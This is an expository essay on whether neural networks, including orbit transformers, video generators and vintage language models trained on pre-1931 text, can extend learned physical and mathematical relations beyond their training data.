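Fine-tuning can also make a model seem to have learned more than it had. Internò and colleagues found that a network that was bad at forecasting a simulated supernova explosion still predicted the energy fairly accurately after full fine-tuning, because it had learned to do so during the fine-tuning.

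A linear probe trained on correct forces can find a combination of internal values that tracks force even if the network doesn't use that combination to make forecasts. Internò and colleagues' results therefore weaken the claim that the transformer contained no information about force, but they don't establish that it forecast orbits by calculating forces.

### From ellipses to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked which features of the original design kept the transformer from learning Newton's law, and changed three of them.

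The first was the tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins starts training with its own random list of numbers, so the network has no indication that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues searched the transformer that Vafa's team had released for a direction in these lists that matched the true coordinate. The best one accounted for 86% of the variation, but nearby positions were badly jumbled, which makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force.

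In small experiments on sine waves, they found that the unexplained share of the variation followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same quality of map. Using fewer bins helped, but it also made positions less precise.

The second change was to drop the bins and train the network directly on the coordinates, with squared error as the loss. Vafa's team had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to the rollout, in which small errors grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed it by adding random noise to the histories during training, much as Pasini and colleagues did with music. With the best noise level, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts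 than the best choice of bins at every amount of training data tested.

These two changes improved the forecasts, but the network still did not represent force precisely. The third change was to shorten the history from 100 positions to two. Newton's law determines acceleration, so for a short time step h it gives

next ≈ 2 × current − previous − h² × current / r³

"Current" stands for the planet's x and y coordinates, and the units are chosen so that G times the star's mass equals 1. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and a network can compute them by addition. The last term is the pull of gravity, so a network that receives only two positions has to calculate something equivalent to it.

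On a circular orbit, each coordinate is a sine wave, and the formula becomes the sine recurrence with a coefficient of 2 − h²/r³, where h is the time step and r is the radius. Liu and colleagues used a time step of 0.2, which gives a coefficient of 1.96 at radius 1 and 1.995 at radius 2. A network given 100 past positions can infer the shape of the orbit from them, so it does not need to have learned how the coefficient depends on the radius. Using many positions also averages out noise.

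Results from linear probes supported this account. When the model had a history of two positions, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999) and the dimensions of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With 100 positions, R² was 0.998 for the ellipse's dimensions and about 0.9 for the force. The longer history also gave more accurate forecasts.

### A limit of the objective or of the setup

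All of these networks were autoregressive, so autoregressive training does not prevent a network from representing force. The failure Vafa's team found depended partly on their bins and the long history.

But the objective did not favour Newton's law either. The network that fitted ellipses forecast better, so a developer choosing between the two networks on their forecasts would have kept that one. Newton's law appeared only when the researchers limited the history to two positions, which removed the information needed to fit an ellipse. They chose two because they already knew that the equations of motion involve acceleration.

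Their setup was also easier because every orbit was around the same star, with the same time step. If the star's mass varies, two positions are not enough to predict the next one, because a heavier star would bend the same path more sharply. A third position would reveal the acceleration and therefore the mass. Vafa's simulated stars varied tenfold in mass, so a model given only two positions could not have predicted their orbits accurately.

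Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the Newtonian representation would handle situations far outside its training data, but they did not test this. There is reason to doubt it, because their training orbits kept the planet between 0.1 and 3.6 units from the star. A network can calculate gravity accurately in that range and still get it wrong at a distance of 10, as the networks that had to learn 1/r² did at new distances. A linear probe with an R² of 0.999 inside the range does not rule out such errors outside it.

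Other researchers have kept next-token prediction and added physics to the training. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained a planetary transformer of about the same size to report each body's next position and its angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The model's orbit forecasts improved, even though it did not use the angular-momentum output to generate them. Giving the network the relative positions and motions of the bodies also helped. Plain next-token training had therefore left room for improvement, but these additions rely on physical knowledge from the designers.

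### Forecasting past a tipping point

Orbits around different stars all look roughly alike. A harder test of the step from law to new conditions is a tipping point, where a small change in a parameter produces a different kind of behaviour. The Lorenz equations, a simple model of air circulation, are a standard example:

- x′ = σ(y − x)
- y′ = x(ρ − z) − y
- z′ = xy − βz

The prime marks a rate of change. With the usual values of σ and β, and ρ somewhat below 24.74, the system settles at one of two fixed points. When ρ is above 24.74, the fixed points no longer attract the system and its motion is chaotic. A model trained only on trajectories that settle has no examples of sustained chaos in its training data.

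*Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that learn many versions of a system at once. Some are recurrent networks, which predict the state one step ahead, and others are neural ODEs, which learn the rates of change. In the standard design, each version of the system has a number l, and every network weight is a constant plus a multiple of l. During training, l often comes to follow the true parameter, such as ρ. To forecast a new regime, the researchers extrapolate l beyond the training range. They identified three reasons this usually fails.

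One problem is that a change in l can affect every connection between variables in the network, whereas ρ appears in only one term of the Lorenz equations. The unwanted effects may be too small to matter in the training range, but they grow in proportion to the distance from it. Trede and colleagues added a penalty that pushes most of these effects to zero.

Another problem is that one number has to control two things that change at different rates. The fixed points are at x = ±√(β(ρ − 1)). If β is 8/3 and ρ rises from 10 to 28, the term with ρ grows by 180%, but their distance from x = 0 grows by only 73%. The remedy is to use two numbers, one for weights that affect how fast disturbances grow or shrink and one for weights that only shift the system's position.

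Neural ODEs trained with the penalty in the calm regime of the Lorenz system reproduced the chaotic regime far beyond the training range. Those trained without it did about equally well in training conditions but failed at the transition to chaos. The second remedy worked on the Selkov oscillator, a model of a chemical reaction in cells. Networks with two separate numbers, trained only on cases that settled to a fixed point, predicted where steady oscillation would begin and end. Adding a second number to the standard design was not enough to achieve this.

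The third problem has no such remedy, and it applies only to networks that predict in discrete steps. Suppose a quantity grows at rate p, so that x′ = px. Over a time step h, it is multiplied by

e^(ph) = 1 + ph + (ph)²/2 + …

A network whose weights change in proportion to p can match 1 + ph but not the squared term. If the largest acceptable error is ε, the forecasts are reliable only while (ph)²/2 ≤ ε, or

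|p| ≤ √(2ε) / h

For a time step of h = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 1.41, and halving h doubles it. For systems with several variables, Trede and colleagues derive a similar limit in which matrices from the trained network replace ph, so a user can calculate it without knowing the true equations.

This limit is useful because researchers can use it to anticipate failure before any data from the new regime exist. But it covers only one source of error and assumes that the network has learned, to a first approximation, how the parameter affects the system, so a forecast inside the limit can still be wrong. The two remedies also assume that the parameter enters the system's equations in a simple way and affects only a few terms.

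Others try to predict a tipping point from warning signs in a system's history, such as slower recovery from disturbances. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) lists several reasons why extending the trend in these signs can fail. The outside pressure may reverse, a different part of the system may become unstable first, or the system may still be too far from the tipping point for the usual approximation to hold. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) describes a network trained on many simulated systems that tip, and reports that it also works on other classes of tipping point and on real data. Such a network may have learned a broader relation, how to recognise an approaching transition, from examples on both sides of many transitions.

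### Balls that move at the wrong speed

Video prediction can test whether a model finds a physical law when it must infer positions and speeds from pixels. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators on videos of simulated balls that rolled, collided or fell. Each generator received the first few frames and produced the rest. The generators were diffusion models, so the results are not direct evidence about autoregressive models.

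In Kang and colleagues' experiments with video models, larger models and more data reduced the error in a rolling ball's speed from 0.022 to 0.012 when the speed was within the training range. This was close to the 0.010 error measured on the true videos. Neither change helped with speeds outside that range. The project page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, describes a model trained on balls with speeds from 2.5 to 4 that tended to speed up slower balls. When the training videos included mirror images, the model sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction, apparently because the closest training example was moving the other way. The researchers call this "case-based" generalisation.

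The models did much better between familiar cases than beyond them. For collisions, the researchers left blocks of starting speeds out of the training data. Errors stayed small when training data surrounded the missing block, even a large one, but were large outside the convex hull of the training speeds. The hull is informative here because it has only two dimensions, one for each ball's speed.

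Performance on new combinations of familiar objects fell in between. People judged 67% of the videos of unseen combinations to be physically abnormal when training covered six combinations, and 10% when it covered 60. Adding combinations probably helped more than adding videos of the same ones would have.

### Video models that continue their own output

Some newer video models generate clips autoregressively but use a diffusion-type method within each clip. *Video-GPT via Next Clip Diffusion* (2025) reports a score more than five points above the runner-up on Physics-IQ, a benchmark in which models receive three seconds of video of a real event and predict the next five seconds. The score measures forecasting and does not establish whether the events were outside the training distribution.

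In a more controlled test, Li, Wang and colleagues (*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, 2026) fine-tuned six pretrained video models on 5,206 simulated videos of lamps hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The models generated video two seconds at a time, using their previous two seconds of output as context.

A pendulum's swing takes slightly longer when it is wider. If T₀ is the period of a very small swing and θ is the largest angle in radians, the period is

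T ≈ T₀ × (1 + θ²/16)

so a swing of 60 degrees takes about 7% longer than one of 10 degrees. Only 1% of the training clips included swings beyond 45 degrees. Yet five of the six models reproduced the longer period after seeing two seconds of a wide swing. Copying can't explain this, because the effect remained when the researchers replaced the history with an artificial swing whose period did not depend on its width. Since wide swings were rare but not absent, the result shows good performance in a thinly covered part of the training distribution.

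Most of the models failed when given a single frame of a lamp held at 60 degrees. Two left the lamp hanging motionless in the air, although both could continue a wide swing correctly. A single frame doesn't show speed, and the models had not learned to treat a lamp at an unfamiliar angle as at rest and about to fall. A model that has learned how a system moves can therefore still make a wrong forecast if it misjudges the starting state. *Apple-π* (2026) reports a related weakness on a benchmark where one kind of motion leads into another, such as a fall followed by a collision. Video models often failed to carry the speed and direction over from the first motion to the second.

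Li and colleagues also tested lamps with pendulum lengths outside the training range of 0.81 to 1.51 metres. For lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, the lamps generated by the best model, Wan, swung at rates that implied lengths within about 6% of the true ones, while the nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away. In these videos, Wan extended the relation between length and period beyond its training range, in contrast to the case-based imitation that Kang and colleagues found.

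However, Wan had been trained on a large collection of other videos, which may have included swinging objects of many lengths. Li and colleagues trained two comparison models without those videos. On videos similar to the training data, the comparison models had about half of Wan's error. But at the new lengths, their swings went beyond the trained range in the right direction in at most 18 of 36 tests, compared with all 36 for Wan. When the scene contained three lamps, the comparison models merged them into a single lamp in the middle, which was the arrangement in every training video.

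Even the pretrained models missed some of the physics. In another experiment, a version of Wan learned to predict how a block rocks on a shaking floor. Its forecasts of the rocking were reasonable, but the predicted block lost only 31% as much speed as it should have when it hit the floor. Impacts are brief, so they contribute little to the training loss. Rare events cause similar problems in real footage. In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) gave video generators the beginnings of 1,487 accidents and mistakes, such as a child starting to stumble. Unless a text prompt described what was about to go wrong, the generators tended to turn the accident back into an ordinary action.

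## Language models trained only on old text

Outsiders who do not know what a large model was trained on cannot easily show that it has gone beyond its training data. Training only on text from before a cutoff date removes much of this difficulty. One defender of the view that neural networks only interpolate predicted that no GPT model trained on text from 1930 or earlier would produce the design of a transistor, the electronic switch and amplifier first built at Bell Labs in 1947. Experimenters could give the model the correct physical constants and far more computing power than anyone had in 1947. The Schrödinger equation, which governs how electrons behave in a crystal, dates from 1926, so in principle the model would need only logic and mathematics to reach the design.

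However, part of the answer was also in print. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld applied for a US patent on a field-effect transistor in 1926 and received it in January 1930. A model trained on patents through 1930 could produce a transistor design by reproducing his. The 1947 device, which used two metal contacts on a germanium crystal, would be a better target.

### Keeping later text out

Models trained only on historical text are called vintage language models. Their training data excludes later discoveries and inventions, along with the vocabulary for them, so a model asked about one can't have read the answer. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that asking a modern model to pretend it is 1930 does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead restate landmark discoveries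 as puzzles without their usual terminology, but a modern model may still recognise a solution it has read.

Even a very small amount of text from after the cutoff date can spoil a test of a vintage model. If one token in ten million came from a later document, a collection of 260 billion tokens would contain 26,000 later tokens. That is about 65 pages, more than enough to explain how a transistor works.

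This leakage can occur when a library records the wrong date for a book or a modern editor adds footnotes to an old one. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a less obvious source while building TypewriterLM, a model with a 1913 cutoff. The catalogue dated some journals by the year the series began, so volumes from decades later passed the filter. As a result, the model gave correct answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

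Training a vintage model to answer questions can also introduce modern ideas, because developers usually take the example answers from a modern model. Luo and colleagues avoided this by accepting only answers whose words all came from a single historical passage or a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

### talkie and its modern twin

The best-known vintage model is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes training it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. A classifier removed documents with anachronistic phrases but missed some. An earlier version could list Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-parameter version also had some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Later training also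 introduced modern influence, because one version of Claude graded talkie's answers and another chatted with it.

Luo and colleagues asked several vintage models about 1,744 historical events. In the table, an event counts as recalled if the answer gave correct information beyond what was in the question. The science questions are multiple-choice, and guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Easy science questions | Recall of events before cutoff | Recall of events after cutoff |
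|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | – | – |

The last column is only weak evidence that little leaked. Before talkie was trained to answer questions, it recalled only 8.8% of the events before its cutoff, although its training data must have covered many more. A model can therefore contain information that a test like this does not reveal.

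To see what difference the old text made, Levine and colleagues trained a second model on modern web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation as talkie. The modern model did better on average. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar in basic language understanding and numeracy.

Bad transcription may explain part of the remaining gap. In a controlled comparison, models learned only 30% as efficiently from machine-transcribed pages as from the same pages transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Modern wording in test questions also disadvantages vintage models. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a set of common-sense questions in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. So a vintage model may fail to rediscover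 something because of transcription errors or modern wording, not because it cannot extend a learned relation.

### Surprise at later events

Levine and colleagues also measured how well talkie anticipated the future. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* and calculated

surprise = −log₂ p(description) / length in bytes

On this scale, a 100-byte description with a surprise of 1.2 is about a million times less probable than one with a surprise of 1.0. Average surprise rose after the cutoff, most for events of the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off.

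This pattern is good evidence that the cutoff mostly worked, since Luo and colleagues found no such rise in a modern model. It is weaker evidence about foresight, because a description can be improbable either because nobody could have foreseen the event or because it contains unfamiliar names and words. Luo and colleagues also used a version of the measure that includes the year, and "1969" is unlikely for a model trained on text up to 1913, whatever happened that year. A better test of forecasting would compare each real event with an invented one described in similar words.

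### Writing Python without having seen a computer

Python is a more direct test of extension, because digital computers and their programming languages came after 1930. Levine and colleagues gave talkie and other vintage models a few Python functions as examples, followed by a problem from HumanEval, a standard programming test. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct, which is a generous standard.

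The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with scale. Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples.

In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. With the letters numbered from 0 to 25, the two rules are:

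- Encode: the remainder of (n + 5) after division by 26
- Decode: the remainder of (n − 5) after division by 26

Counting from a = 0, the letter x is number 23. Encoding adds 5 to get 28, which leaves a remainder of 2, or c, when divided by 26. Decoding gives 2 − 5 = −3, and Python's remainder operation turns that into 23, or x again. talkie copied the encoding line and changed the plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues write that this success "suggests an understanding of inverse functions".

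Books from before 1931 describe ciphers of this kind and teach that subtraction undoes addition. The notation was new, but the prompt supplied it. If talkie did use the idea of an inverse, it made a real but modest extension by applying a familiar relation in an unfamiliar notation. It was also lucky, because the same edit would fail in programming languages that give −3 as the remainder instead of 23.

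Random edits to the encoding line could also explain talkie's success. The line contains four arithmetic operators, and each could be swapped for one of four others. One of these 16 swaps is correct, so a model that copied the line and made one swap at random would succeed at least once in 100 attempts more than 99% of the time, without any idea of an inverse. The share of talkie's attempts that used the minus sign would be much more informative than a single success. Another useful test would be a cipher that multiplies each number by 5. Undoing it means multiplying by 21, because 5 × 21 = 105 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 26, and a model can't produce that step by changing an operator.

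### Larger and later versions

In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a model at the level of GPT-3, which they hoped to release that summer. They estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest vintage models. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, found that talkie's conversational version did poorly even at filling in missing text. It did better at writing passages that might have appeared in a given historical setting, and outscored GPT-4o on that task.

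Other projects have added languages and cutoff dates. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model of classical Chinese, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918. *Wieszcz-XIX* also describes Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Bell Labs built the transistor in 1947, a year after the latest cutoff, so comparing these models could show how much the physics from 1913 to 1946 helps a model anticipate it.

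### GPT-1900 and the physics of 1905

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried to get a vintage model to rediscover quantum mechanics and relativity. In his project, Machina Mirabilis, he trained GPT-1900 on 22 billion tokens of text, then on physics texts and examples of questions and answers. The model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a last stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model had to explain observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal.

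The Chinese journalist 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, summarises results reported in a *Nature* feature. GPT-1900 usually produced sentences that sounded like physics of the period but failed to connect the observations. But once, it explained the photoelectric effect by proposing that light breaks up into many independent pulses.

This is close to Einstein's explanation of 1905, in which light comes in separate portions of energy. But George Stokes had proposed in 1897 that X-rays were a succession of independent pulses, so the model could have taken the idea from its training data and applied it to light. Pulses alone don't explain the effect either. Einstein's theory gives each portion an energy of

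E = h × f

where f is the frequency of the light and h is a constant. This is why brighter light frees more electrons but not faster ones.

Leakage makes even the partial success uncertain. According to the card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model includes some data from after 1900, and Hla built a separate version to exclude it. The card for *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* gives 1905 as the cutoff for the physics texts. Max Planck introduced quanta of energy in December 1900, so those texts may discuss them. Luo and colleagues also report that GPT-1900 learned how to answer questions from text that modern language models wrote freely.

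The failures are not much more informative. GPT-1900 scored 36.7% on easy science questions, and its score of 23.9% on harder ones was no better than guessing. A model that weak would probably fail to derive relativity whether or not autoregressive models can extend relations.

### The relativity test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar test for artificial general intelligence at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Researchers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

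Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that current language models would fail such a test. Zahavy also works at Google DeepMind, where he helped to build the proof-writing system AlphaProof. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A scientist gets from experience to new axioms by an intuitive jump, then deduces their consequences and compares them with experience.
2. Induction, or finding patterns in data, could not have produced the axioms of general relativity, because Newton's theory already fitted almost all the data.
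3. Deduction could not have produced them either, because it has to start from axioms.
4. They came from abduction, which means inventing an explanation for a surprising fact. Einstein did this by imagining physical experiences.
5. Language models have no physical experience to draw on, so they cannot make the jump.

The second premise is historically accurate. Experiments had shown that gravitational and inertial mass were equal to within about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. Zahavy infers that a system driven by prediction error would have had almost no error to correct.

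That inference wrongly equates a language model's error in predicting physicists' words with the error of Newton's law in predicting orbits. The model trains on physicists' writing, and its loss measures only the first error. Physicists of the time wrote about Mercury's drift and, after 1905, about the conflict between relativity and a force that acts instantly at a distance. Zahavy grants that a model could find this conflict, much as it finds a bug in a program, but says that finding a fault is different from repairing it.

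He also considers whether Einstein was simplifying the theory instead of compressing the data. He answers that Einstein's equations became more complicated before they became simple, so a system that selected for simplicity would have added a planet instead. This is true of a system that accepts only immediate improvements, but a search that keeps several unfinished theories and compares them later would not have to stop at the added planet.

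The third premise is logically correct, but a program can guess axioms and use deduction to reject the bad ones. Zahavy partly accepts this. A mistaken assumption about static gravitational fields delayed Einstein by two years, and Zahavy thinks existing systems could find such errors by trying different subsets of the axioms. The dispute is therefore about whether a language model would ever propose the right axiom.

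For the last two premises, Zahavy relies on what Einstein called the happiest thought of his life, that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. But symbols can express this thought as well. If x is the distance an object has fallen, every object obeys x″ = g, where x″ is its acceleration and g is the same for all of them. An observer who falls from rest has fallen ½gt² after a time t. Measured from the observer, the object's position is

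y = x − ½gt², so y″ = g − g = 0

Gravity disappears from the equation for objects of any mass. Treating this as a principle for all of physics, including light, was a further decision that does not follow from the algebra. Zahavy argues that this decision depended on physical intuition, but his main evidence is one physicist's recollections. Planck arrived at energy quanta differently, by trying to justify a formula that already matched measurements of radiation from hot bodies.

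Zahavy also says that the ARC grid puzzles test abduction, since solvers must infer a hidden rule from a few examples. Language models solve some of these puzzles, so by his account they can perform a kind of abduction. His claim that they are "structurally incapable" of the jump then rests entirely on their lack of physical grounding. He cites the orbit transformer that never found Newton's law, but its failure depended partly on the tokens and long history it used. He proposes giving AI systems interactive simulations for trying out thought experiments.

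Einstein had the thought about falling in 1907 and published the principle he drew from it that year, so a collection that ended in 1911, Hassabis's cutoff, could contain the principle. The text may then already include the jump that Zahavy thinks a model can't make. The model would still have to come up with curved spacetime, which Einstein turned to in 1912, but Zahavy considers it plausible that a modern model could derive general relativity from the assumptions Einstein had by 1915. A cutoff of 1906 would test both steps.

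A model's failure on either version would be weak evidence of a fundamental limit, since nearly every physicist of the time would have failed too. The wording of the question can also give away the answer. For example, when Hla described the elevator thought experiment to GPT-1900, he had already chosen which of many possible situations deserved attention.

### Theorems that nobody had proved

A test that uses open problems in mathematics needs no cutoff date, because no text contains the solution. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist who worked on the orbit experiment, called the result real conceptual progress. The AI had not relied on brute-force search and had introduced some small new abstractions, but it had also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

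In November 2026, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI, and Sloan (2026), in *The human voice*, praises the note that announced it. The hypothesis concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. Apart from zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every number at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly ½.

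Computers had already checked the first ten trillion of these zeros, and all of them fitted, so anyone forecasting the next one would have said it would fit too. But such evidence can mislead. The Mertens conjecture, a related claim about whole numbers, held in every case anyone had calculated, yet Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985. A proof covers every zero, including the infinitely many that computers will never check.

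Systems that find proofs often do much more than predict the next token. In AlphaProof, a language model proposes steps in Lean, a formal language whose software checks each step. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to propose successful steps, and a search program explores many partial proofs. For the hardest problems, the system also generates variations of the problem and trains on them before returning to the original.

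Checking each step can greatly increase a model's chance of completing a proof. Suppose a proof needs 40 steps and a model finds each correct step 60% of the time. It would write the whole proof correctly about once in 750 million attempts. If it could try each step ten times and always recognise the correct one, it would succeed 99.6% of the time. Lean can do only part of this checking. It rejects invalid steps but accepts valid ones that don't help complete the proof, so the system also has to learn which partial proofs look promising.

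Alpöge's proof was a collaboration with an AI, so it does not show what the AI could have done alone. Anthropic (2026) describes a similar collaboration in a physics result from OpenAI, in which people identified the problem and a model found a simpler general formula.

Even so, a new theorem is stronger evidence than a good score on new exercises. New textbook exercises can usually be solved with the same methods as earlier ones, whereas experts who knew those methods have failed to solve famous open problems. Solving such a problem requires at least a new combination of known ideas, and perhaps a longer argument than any in the training data. This extends a relation in the same sense as with the text operations and bracket strings, but the task is much harder. The whole system, including its checker and any human partners, deserves the credit.

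But a proof does not need new premises. The axioms and the statement to be proved exist before the work begins, and a checker can confirm the result. New abstractions add no premises if they are definitions, since a reader could replace each new term with its meaning and the theorem would still follow from the old axioms. By contrast, the principle Einstein drew from the falling observer did not follow from Newton's axioms, and no program could have checked it.

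Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences, so the proofs do not refute it. A counterexample would be an AI system that proposed a new physical principle which later experiments confirmed. Confirmation could take years. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, but astronomers did not measure the bending of starlight by the Sun until 1919.
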